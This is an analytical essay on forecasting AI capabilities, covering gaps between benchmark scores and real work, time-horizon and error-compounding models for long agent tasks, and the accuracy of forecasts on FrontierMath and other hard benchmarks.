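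Epoch AI's test of its own research group's work, published the same week, allows a direct comparison with benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. When Epoch's staff graded the models' work by hand against the standard for an employee, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. A forecaster using only the index would have expected the two to do about equally well.

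None of the models reached the employee standard, but two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt, and have trouble picking out the most important findings. An automatic test of whether a program runs would miss most of these faults. This evaluation covers only six models and one organization's work, so it can't show whether the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing or shrinking.

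### Agents at work inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies have better data on ordinary work, because their researchers now give agents real tasks all day. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) grouped researchers' requests by how long each would have taken a person. From January to July, success rates generally rose in several groups. But over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

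OpenAI published a follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Its main figure, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), is that agents finished 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If success falls steadily as tasks get longer, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work is between two and three hours, 13 to 20 times shorter than the work week reported for METR's new suite.

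Success also varied greatly by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of requests to check on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). Anyone who forecast an agent's success only from how long a task takes humans would miss this difference.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) uses such figures to argue that forecasters have been misled. Naam compares horizons at 80% success instead of 50%. Faisal reports that Naam calculates an adjusted 80% horizon on internal work of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates for the same models based on METR's graph are about six and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times higher. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, gives figures more than 100 times higher.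 Naam attributes the gap to benchmark tasks, which have to be clear-cut enough for a program to grade, whereas real work is messy.

Naam's main point about levels is sound, and METR has long made a similar one. METR warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most jobs, and that its human times are closer to those of a new hire or freelancer than to those of an employee who knows the project. A task that takes that employee ten minutes might take a newcomer two hours. Some of the gap could therefore come from comparing an agent with a newcomer on METR's suite and with an expert on internal work. A horizon of a week does not imply that a company can leave an agent alone for a week's worth of its research.

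The size of the gap is less certain. Naam derived the benchmark horizons in this comparison from the models' scores on a general index of ability, not from METR's measurements. A rough check suggests that this conversion can give high values. In February, METR's 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was little more than an hour. Doubling every 3.6 months would have raised it to four or five hours by September, but Naam's converted figure for the leading model on 1 September is 26.7 hours. Using the lower figure would reduce the ratio to OpenAI's internal horizon from the 133 that Naam reports to about 20.

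Horizons at 80% are also very sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete, which Naam lists among critics' objections. In the earlier example, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6 had an 80% horizon of 71 minutes. If 10% of requests are impossible, perhaps because they lack necessary information, or if the classifier wrongly marks 10% as failures, the 80% horizon falls to 22.5 minutes, while the 50% horizon falls only to 8.3 hours. If 20% of requests are impossible, the model has no 80% horizon. METR removes faulty tasks from its suite, but a researcher's daily requests aren't screened in this way.

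The best reply to Naam is that if the gap is constant, forecasters can still get useful warning from METR's graph by adding a delay. If internal horizons are always 33 times shorter than benchmark ones, they still double just as often. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so ordinary work would lag the benchmark by 18 months at the current doubling time, or by about three years at the long-run doubling time of seven months.

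This reply fails if the gap keeps growing, and Naam argues that it does. From June to October, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts, and Faisal reports that the gap roughly tripled. Part of that increase must come from Naam's choice of forecasts. At METR's doubling time, a benchmark horizon would have grown only about 2.2-fold in four months, so the gap could have tripled only if the internal horizon had shrunk.

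The internal tasks may also have become harder. According to OpenAI, its researchers increasingly give agents longer and higher-level work. When an agent becomes reliable at one kind of two-hour task, researchers may start giving it two-hour tasks they would previously have done themselves. The success rate could then stay the same while the agent improves. To separate changes in the agent from changes in the tasks, a company would have to keep a fixed sample of real requests and rerun it with each new model. Without that, four months of data is too little to show whether the gap between performance on ordinary work and the benchmark trend is steady or growing.

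Agents with short horizons at 80% success can still be very useful, because people can check the work and step in. By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were doing 3.1 workdays of labor for every human workday in its research organization. METR estimated that AI abilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes this result and adds that AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

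That estimate can't settle the dispute with Naam, because it relies partly on progress on the same kind of benchmark index. The evidence on how Anthropic's researchers use agents might settle it, but little of that evidence is public. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative.

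## From separate steps to whole software projects

To calculate its horizon, METR treats each task as a single unit with a single length. But a long software project usually consists of stages, such as finding a bug, changing the database and updating the interface, and each stage is much easier to test than the whole project. A forecaster can therefore measure how often an agent completes each stage and combine the results into a prediction for the project.

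### Multiplying the stages

Suppose a project consists of four repairs, all of which must succeed, and an agent completes each one 80% of the time. The simplest forecast is the product:

P(project) = q₁ × q₂ × q₃ × q₄ = 0.8⁴ = 41%

Here q₂ is the chance of completing the second repair when the first is already correct, and so on. With that definition, the formula follows from the rules of probability and doesn't require the repairs to be independent. It does require good measurements of q₂, q₃ and q₄. Testers usually start the agent from code in which someone else has done the earlier repairs correctly, and they assume that the agent's own correct code would serve equally well. (Exact-match scoring multiplies digits in the same way, which is how it turned gradual progress in arithmetic into jumps.)

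Now suppose the agent completes the whole project only 10% of the time. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, call the logarithm of the mismatch the horizon residual:

residual = ln(expected / observed) = ln(0.41 / 0.10) = 1.41

A residual of zero means that the project succeeds as often as its stages predict, and a residual of 1.41 means that it succeeds about a quarter as often. The residual can also be negative, for example if the agent notices during the third repair that the first was wrong and corrects it.

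A low success rate on a long project is therefore not enough to show that length itself causes trouble. Peng and colleagues separate three sources of decline:

| Source | What happens | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| More stages | Each stage is as easy as before, but more of them must succeed | Multiply the measured success rates of the stages |
| Harder stages | Longer projects contain more difficult or ambiguous stages | Compare projects whose stages are equally difficult |
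| Damage from earlier work | Earlier mistakes, altered code or a long transcript make later stages harder | Repeat the run with a clean history or corrected code |

In the example, having four stages instead of one explains the fall from 80% to 41%. If the forecaster measured the stages of this same project, the four rates already reflect their difficulty. The further fall to 10% must then come from damage done by earlier work or from differences between the two tests. For instance, an agent tested on one stage at a time may have been told more about what to do or allowed more attempts.

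Researchers can also divide the residual among the stages by comparing each stage's success rate from a prepared start with its rate in a continuous run. This shows at which stage the mismatch appears, but it may have begun earlier, because a mistake in the first repair may cause no trouble until the third.

The forecaster also has to multiply the success rates within each project before averaging across projects. Suppose the agent completes 95% of the stages in half of its projects and 65% in the other half. Averaging first gives 80% per stage, and so a forecast that the agent will finish 0.8⁴, or 41%, of its projects. But it will finish 0.95⁴, or 81%, of the first half and 0.65⁴, or 18%, of the second, so the correct forecast is about 50%.

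Peng and colleagues proposed this comparison but did not carry it out. They found no earlier study that had done all of it, though two benchmarks come close.

### Seven projects, milestone by milestone

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides part of the history of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, about 14 per project. Each milestone adds a coherent piece of functionality and changes 27 files on average. In the separate test, an agent starts each milestone from the project's correct code at that point, while in the continuous test it keeps building on its own code.

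Leading models scored over 80% on separate milestones, but the best score in a continuous run was 38%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The largest drop was on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% on separate milestones and 21.1% in the continuous run.

Neither score is the kind of success rate that the product formula needs. Putting the 80% into the formula for fourteen stages gives 4.4%, which would wrongly suggest that the agents did far better than forecast. The benchmark gives partial credit, combining the share of required tests that the agent fixes with the share of its changes to test results that are improvements. An agent that fixes eight of ten required tests and breaks two that used to work scores 81% on the milestone without completing it. By the stricter standard of passing every test, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the best continuous result,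 at 13.4% of milestones.

The 38% is also an average over milestones, not the share of projects finished. Testing the product forecast would require measuring how often agents fully complete each milestone, combining those rates according to how the milestones depend on each other, and comparing the result with how often agents finish a whole project.

The comparison is still evidence of damage from earlier work. An average over milestones doesn't fall just because there are more of them, so if the milestones had no effect on one another, the continuous score would also be about 80%. Deng and colleagues found that agents kept adding new features at a nearly steady pace throughout the continuous run, but broke more and more of what already worked. If an agent breaks a test early and never repairs it, that can lower the agent's score on many later milestones, so a few mistakes may account for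 much of the drop.

### Repairs that inherit earlier repairs

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler design. It grouped 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects into 100 chains, nearly all of which contain three bugs in overlapping parts of the code. Seven models worked through the chains under two conditions. In one, the code always contained the original developers' fixes for the earlier bugs, and in the other it contained the agent's own changes.

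Average accuracy per bug was 58.9% with the developers' fixes and 36.5% with the agent's own. Letting the agent keep its conversation from the earlier repairs made little difference (36.9%). The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 show where the loss occurred:

| Starting code | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' earlier fixes | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| Agent's own earlier changes | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |

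Later bugs were easier than earlier ones when the starting code was correct, so harder stages can't explain the decline. In the basic set-up, 48% of failures on the second and third bugs (318 of 663) were on bugs that the same model had fixed when it started from correct code. When Jin and colleagues could trace such a failure to one file, the agent had usually left out part of an earlier fix rather than changed too much.

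The share of chains in which every repair succeeded fell much less, from 20.0% to 17.0%. Jin and colleagues consider this figure less informative because one failed repair makes the whole chain count as a failure, but it is the figure the product formula predicts. For three bugs, each with a 58.9% chance of repair, the formula gives 20.4%. They did not calculate a horizon residual, but their two figures imply one of about ln(20.0 / 17.0) = 0.16, far below the 1.41 in the example.

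Accuracy per bug could fall by more than a third while success on whole chains barely changed because the successes were concentrated in the same chains. If agents working on their own code had an independent 36.5% chance of fixing each bug, they would complete 4.9% of three-bug chains. They completed 17%, presumably because an agent that repairs the first bug properly leaves sound code for the next repair. An agent that fails on the first bug often fails on later ones too, which lowers accuracy per bug but not success on whole chains, since that chain has already failed. In this benchmark, multiplying the success rates of the separate stages gave a good forecast of how often agents would complete a whole chain, but the separate scores greatly overestimated how many bugs they would fix.

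A residual this small is uncertain. Peng and colleagues cite an audit in which an AI judge disagreed with 32.4% of the verdicts of tests taken from developers' own code changes, and grading errors on that scale could easily hide or create a three-percentage-point difference. Some tests in the chains also check for details that no bug report mentioned, so part of the apparent damage may be unavoidable. Jin and colleagues kept only chains in which another model had fixed more than half of the bugs when starting from correct code. Three repairs is also a small number, and the residual could be much larger in a project with 30.

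### Small gains and long tasks

The product formula has a more encouraging side. If a model completes each step with probability p and a single mistake ruins the task, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out how quickly H grows when p is close to 1. For a 50% chance of success:

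| Accuracy per step | Steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

If a model's accuracy on each step rises from 99% to 99.9%, it can complete tasks ten times longer, but its score on a benchmark of single steps rises by only 0.9 percentage points.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy per step stays constant by giving models a list of words, each with a number, and then naming one word per turn. The models had to keep a running total of the numbers, which requires no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even the best of them, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 answering without reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, its chance would not have fallen to 50% until turn 69.

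Accuracy per step therefore fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the transcripts so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the transcript contained, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. Larger models were more accurate after a long, correct transcript, but errors still lowered their accuracy. This is direct evidence that earlier errors reduce later accuracy, because the transcripts had the same length and format and differed only in how many answers were wrong.

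Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this weakness, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in a single reply. At 80% accuracy, OpenAI's GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

GPT-5's 2,176 steps correspond, by the formula, to an accuracy of 99.990% per step, and Claude's 432 to 99.948%. In a test of 1,000 single steps, the two models would average 0.1 and 0.5 mistakes, so the test would usually fail to tell them apart. To forecast performance on long tasks, a tester needs either a huge number of single steps or tasks of intermediate length.

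Running a project is much more complex than adding numbers, and an agent can also lose track of the plan. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) gradually lengthened tasks in four settings, including websites and databases, and collected more than 3,100 runs. As the tasks grew, planning mistakes and forgotten instructions came to dominate the failures. A forecast based on single steps will miss these failures, because a single step requires little planning and gives the agent little to forget.

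In principle, agents could make up for this by correcting their mistakes, which the formula for H doesn't account for. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, by Shaohuang Wang, Jinghao Wen and colleagues (2026), examines 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared in the record before the end, but in most of those runs no agent acted on it. An AI model did the labeling, and because the sample includes only failed runs, we can't tell from it how often agents recover.

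### A constant rate of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord applied similar reasoning to METR's data. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its success rate then declines like a radioactive substance:

success = 0.5^(t / T)

where t is the length of the task and T is the agent's 50% horizon. Doubling the length squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks will complete a quarter of its two-hour tasks. Such a pattern would arise if tasks consisted of many subtasks and failure in any one was fatal.

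The model also predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15. The fit was worse for people. They completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of 6% at 12 hours. Their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data mixed people of different ability.

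In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant rate for AI agents too. The reason, explained in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, was an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve:

success = 0.5^((t / T)^k)

The failure rate is constant when k = 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

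| Task length | Success if k = 1 | Success if k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% |
| 10 times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% |

The difference greatly affects forecasts from short tasks. Suppose an agent follows the curve with k = 0.6 and completes 84% of six-minute tasks. A forecaster who assumed a constant failure rate would predict a success rate of 0.84¹⁰, or 17%, on one-hour tasks, but the agent would complete 50% of them. Extrapolating from long tasks to very high reliability is just as uncertain. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and puts the 99% horizon 20 times higher.

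A falling curve of this kind can appear even if agents don't become more reliable as they work through a task. Suppose there are two kinds of task, and an agent has a 10% chance of failing in each hour of work on one kind and a 50% chance on the other. On an equal mixture, it completes 70% of one-hour tasks and 22% of eight-hour tasks. A constant failure rate based on the one-hour result would predict only 6% at eight hours, so the rate seems to fall even though it is constant for each kind of task.

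Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves of success against task length can't rule it out. Repeated runs of the same task can help, because if tasks differ greatly, an agent will tend to succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. Zhao reanalyzed METR's repeated runs and found no clear evidence that any model's failure rate falls over the course of a task. For five leading models in METR's earlier suite, the evidence suggested that the rate rises, but only under assumptions that can't be checked with the data. The result could also arise because the time a task takes humans is only loosely related to how difficult it is for models.

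The cause of the curve's shape matters for predicting the outcome of one particular project, but not for predicting the average score on a suite of tasks. If tasks of the same length have very different failure rates, testing the project's own stages will predict its outcome better than looking up its length on an average curve. *The Horizon Gap* by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists as an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability on such tasks.

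### The dispute over longer puzzles

The most publicized claim that models fail when simple tasks get longer came from *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025). They tested models trained to reason, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on four puzzles whose size they could vary. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

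Accuracy fell to zero on every puzzle once the puzzle passed a certain size. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their limit of 64,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

On the Tower of Hanoi, a constant error rate per move can produce a similar collapse, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that gets 99.5% of moves right would solve the puzzle 86% of the time with five disks, 53% with seven, 8% with nine and less than 1% with ten. Sinha and colleagues interpret the failures similarly, noting that the models follow the correct plan for many moves before they slip, which suggests they have trouble carrying out the plan, not finding it. Compounding errors alone would not explain why the models reasoned less on larger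 puzzles.

Another critic, Lawsen (2025), blamed the test in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for only 12 or 13 disks. But most models failed before nine disks, and the full solution for eight takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that models cut their answers short, citing a reply in which a model wrote that it would stop to keep the answer from getting too long. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models usually succeeded, though there were few trials. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so writing it shows that a model knows the method but not that it could write out all 32,767 moves, which an agent that can run code would not need to do.

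Lawsen's strongest objection concerns River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, but Shojaee and colleagues had counted the models' answers as failures. They replied that accuracy mostly collapsed at three pairs, which is solvable. That version takes only 11 crossings, so a small error rate per move can't explain the failures. The individual decisions must have been harder than on the Tower of Hanoi, where models could get through more than 100 moves. So the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty across different puzzles.

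Later tests gave mixed results. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) left out the unsolvable versions of River Crossing and found that models could solve some versions with more than 100 pairs, but they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. GPT-5's 2,176 additions in one reply outnumber the 2,047 moves that 11 disks require, but looking up and adding a number is easier than choosing a legal move. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), whose puzzles include River Crossing, still reports limits as the puzzles become more complex.

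## Forecasts of FrontierMath and other hard benchmarks

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even when the tasks have little in common. Forecasters can therefore combine many results, largely from easier tests, into one score for general ability, and use it to predict performance on a test that today's models mostly fail. Mathematics is a good field for checking such predictions because AI went from school problems to some of the most famous open problems in about two years.

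### One score from many tests

In 2024, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto looked for common factors in models' benchmark scores. They used principal component analysis, in which the first component is the weighted sum of scores that preserves as much of the variation between models as possible. This component accounted for about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores, according to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025). Ruan and colleagues used the top three components as measures of ability, and assumed that scores on a benchmark follow an S-shaped curve as these measures rise.

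A component built from easy tests stops being useful once models get full marks on all of them. Ho and colleagues avoid this by placing models and benchmarks on a single scale. An old model and a new one may never have taken the same test, but a chain of overlapping tests connects them. Epoch AI applies the method to new results as they arrive and publishes the scores, on a different scale, as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The formula is the logistic curve with an added slope:

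score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

The slope depends on how much a benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. If the questions are about equally hard, models go from failing most to solving most within a small range of ability, so the slope is steep. On Ho and colleagues' original scale, GPT-4o had an ability of 1.77, OpenAI's o1 2.28 and GPT-5 2.65, and the best models gained about 0.55 a year. The table applies these numbers to two invented benchmarks, both with a difficulty of 3.

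| Ability | Score with slope 2 | Score with slope 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.77 (GPT-4o) | 8% | 0.1% |
| 2.28 (o1) | 19% | 1% |
| 2.65 (GPT-5) | 33% | 11% |
| 3.20 (one year after GPT-5) | 60% | 77% |
| 3.75 (two years after) | 82% | 99% |

Forecasting a score from a model's ability requires knowing the benchmark's difficulty and slope, and neither is known for a new and very hard benchmark. Suppose the best model has an ability of 2.0 and scores 2%, and ability grows by 0.55 a year. If the slope is 6, the difficulty is 2.65, and models will reach 50% in 14 months. If the slope is 2, the difficulty is 3.95, and they will take three and a half years. Ho and colleagues suspect that this problem makes their own fit overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since most of the available scores are on the flat part of the curve.

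Their fit is good where data are plentiful, accounting on average for 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results. The ability score also predicted the logarithm of METR's time horizons well (R² = 0.85, where 1 is perfect), and better than a single benchmark typically did (median R² = 0.62). This is encouraging because agent tasks are harder than most of the 38 benchmarks used to calculate the score. But Ho and colleagues chose the models for this check at random, so the fit included models released after some of those it predicted, and data from later models would not be available for a real forecast.

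### A formula and 421 people

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues, several of them at the safety lab Apollo Research, published a forecast of how the best AI agents would perform in January 2026. Companies no longer disclosed how much compute they used, so the researchers started from a model's release date. They used the date to predict the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and choose the better one. These ratings work like chess ratings and had risen in nearly a straight line over time. The researchers then used an S-shaped curve to convert the predicted rating into a benchmark score.

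They chose this route after testing six on past data. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. These were the typical errors for leading models, in percentage points:

| Starting point | Directly to the score | Through the chat rating | Through the first component |
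|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

The first component did slightly better than the chat rating, but few of the newest models had the benchmark scores needed to calculate that component. The back-tests have two weaknesses that Apollo's forecasts share. Some of the back-tests covered only two months, whereas the forecast looked ahead almost a year. The back-tests also used tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, so they did not show that the method works for agents.

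In a survey, 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI and the survey's organizers analyzed the answers after the year ended. The table compares the median answers with the forecasts from Apollo's formula and the best scores at the end of the year. For the first two benchmarks, Apollo's forecasts assume that developers put real effort into the software around the model. For RE-Bench, Apollo had data only from agents with little such tuning.

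| Benchmark | Apollo's formula | Survey median | Best score at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; an expert scores 1) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | – | 40% | 40.7% |

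On the first two benchmarks, the formula and the people made almost the same forecasts, which were somewhat too high on software repair and much too low on cybersecurity. Part of the error must lie in the link between general ability and scores on each benchmark, because faster growth in general ability than expected would, on its own, have made every forecast too low.

Faulty questions are probably part of the reason scores on SWE-Bench Verified fell short of the forecast. Apollo's curve assumed that a perfect model would score 100%, but Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems are flawed. Scaling the forecast to a maximum of 92% would lower it from 87% to 80%. Epoch's analyst still doubts that flaws alone kept the scores so low, because 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model.

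Apollo noticed that carefully tuned agents did little better than simple ones on Cybench, and guessed that few people had yet tried to tune them. A forecast based on those scores would miss any gain from later tuning. Some survey respondents expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores because they might suggest that the companies' models were dangerous.

The formula's forecast differed most from people's forecasts on RE-Bench, where people were nearly right. Apollo's formula predicted that agents would match the expert score around December 2026, but they did so at least a year earlier. That was still within Apollo's 95% interval, which ran from August 2025 to May 2033 and was too wide to rule out much. Apollo had warned that its method ignored the new practice of letting models reason for longer, and this omission probably contributed to the error. The final score of 1.13 covers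 only five of the seven problems.

The survey's respondents were unusually interested in fast AI progress. The organizers recruited them mainly through social media and a newsletter. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their uncertainty was realistic, though. For four of the five benchmarks, 76% to 87% of their 80% intervals contained the result, and for Cybench 70% did.

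### Why 40% was partly luck

The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was close to the eventual result because errors in opposite directions offset each other. When the survey opened, the best score was 2%. Within weeks, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. The median forecast was around 30% below the eventual result before that announcement and around 10% above it afterwards. o3 later scored only 18.7% in Epoch AI's own test, so some respondents had started from a figure that was too high.

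Epoch's analyst extrapolated from easier problems to harder ones, and expected a score well above 50%, with 75% seeming reasonable. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level, so the analyst reasoned that models would score about 75% if they could soon solve most graduate problems. But the levels did not separate the problems that models could solve from those they couldn't. Some difficult problems were easy to answer with an informal guess, without a proof.

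The answer key was also faulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In the main set of 300, Epoch corrected 123 and removed five. If every error had prevented a correct answer from counting, the highest possible score before the update would have been about 57%, and a score of 40.7% would have meant solving 71% of the sound problems. Many of the errors were probably less serious. Still, the respondents were predicting scores on a faulty benchmark, and their forecast might have proved too low on a corrected version.

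### The jump to 94%

Forecasts for 2026 were less accurate. In August 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd predicted, as part of a forecasting panel, that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. This was more optimistic than most of the panel. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd also predicted a score of 23% by the end of 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming contest benchmark, but the best score passed 50% a year before then.

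FrontierMath now has 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 43 exceptionally difficult ones in Tier 4. Todd's figure of 40% matches Epoch's 40.7% for the main set, Tiers 1–3, so the 32% forecast and the 94% result most likely refer to those tiers too. If so, the June corrections came between the 40% and 94% results, and some of the rise may come from the repaired answer key.

Todd names two mistakes: assuming a rate of progress halfway between the slow trend before 2024 and the faster one since, and underestimating how much small gains at low scores matter. On the logistic curve, going from 2% to 4% raises the log-odds by 0.7, almost as much as going from 10% to 20% (0.8) and much more than going from 10% to 12% (0.2).

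Extrapolating on the right scale, log-odds, could have given an accurate forecast, but the result depends on the starting point. The score rose from 2% at the end of 2024 to 40.7% a year later, or from −3.9 to −0.4 in log-odds. Nine more months at that rate would give 2.3, or a score of 91%, close to the actual 94%. But the 2% was from just before o3. Starting a few weeks later, from Epoch's figure of 18.7% for o3, the same calculation gives only 61%. Someone making this forecast in December 2025 would have had to decide, with no good way to know, whether o3 was part of the trend or a single leap.

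### From school problems to the Riemann hypothesis

People usually learn mathematics in stages, from school exercises through competition problems to research. AI passed the same stages in roughly the same order.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, recalls that a few years ago people mocked leading models for failing to multiply numbers reliably. In mid-2024, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on open problems notes, high-school mathematics was still a challenge. The table lists what followed, including two results on Millennium Prize Problems, a set of seven questions with a prize of a million dollars each.

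| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Meta's largest Llama 3 model scores 96.8% on the GSM8K school problems |
| July 2025 | Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad but miss the hardest problem |
| December 2025 | The best FrontierMath score is 40.7% |
| 20 May 2026 | OpenAI announces that an AI has disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart |
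| July 2026 | Several systems get full marks at the Olympiad |
| September 2026 | The best FrontierMath score is 94%, and AI solves the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow |
| October 2026 | OpenAI releases results on 372 open problems |
| 20 November 2026 | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proves the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers |

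AI took about a year to get from school problems to an Olympiad gold medal, ten more months to reach the unit distance conjecture, and another six to reach the Riemann hypothesis. The stages also overlapped, since AI disproved the conjecture two months before it had a chance to solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad, a contest for teenagers.

Forecasters mostly predicted the order of milestones correctly, but their dates were badly wrong. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium problem, was about 2054, according to Todd. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a more optimistic median estimate from experts in November 2025, a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or give substantial help, by 2040. AI did so ten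 months later. Todd had estimated a 7% chance by December 2027, partly because of a belief that finding a new idea would be much harder than solving a difficult problem with a known answer.

Open problems are harder than benchmark problems, on average. But forecasting when AI will first solve an open problem differs from forecasting a benchmark score, because one success among thousands of attempts is enough. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of solving each of 4,000 open problems, and the attempts are independent. It would be expected to score only 0.1% on a benchmark made of such problems, but it would have a 98% chance of solving at least one. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October release began with about 4,000 problems. The model had results for 372 of them, or 9%, and 63% of those results were full solutions.

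Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, make a related complaint about announcements of solved problems. Companies publish their successes but rarely report the number of failures, the cost, or how much mathematicians helped, so nobody can compute a success rate or a trend from the announcements. Their remedy is a benchmark of 68 problems posed or studied by Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Bloom, who keeps the main catalog of Erdős problems, chose the 68 from 652 open problems for their difficulty and interest.

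Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results, which show that the stages were still far apart. With $300 and 72 hours per problem, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and four other models solved none. The best score on the older FrontierMath that month was 94%. The Erdős test also requires a model to write its proof in Lean, a language that a computer can check, which adds difficulty. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical English, but a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines.

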